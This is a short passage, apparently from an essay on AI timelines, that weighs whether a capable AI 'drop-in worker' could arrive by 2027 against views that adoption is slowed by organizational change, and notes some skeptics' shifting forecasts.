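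They also expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by what AI can do. If AI designs a drug in a week, for example, clinical trials may still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so their view does not rule out a drop-in worker in 2027. But if companies have to reorganize before they benefit from such an agent, it will not be the easily adopted worker that Aschenbrenner described.

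Some skeptics have moved closer to the AI Futures Project's view. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. That timeline still allows for three years in which agents are extremely capable but an employer can't treat one like a new hire.
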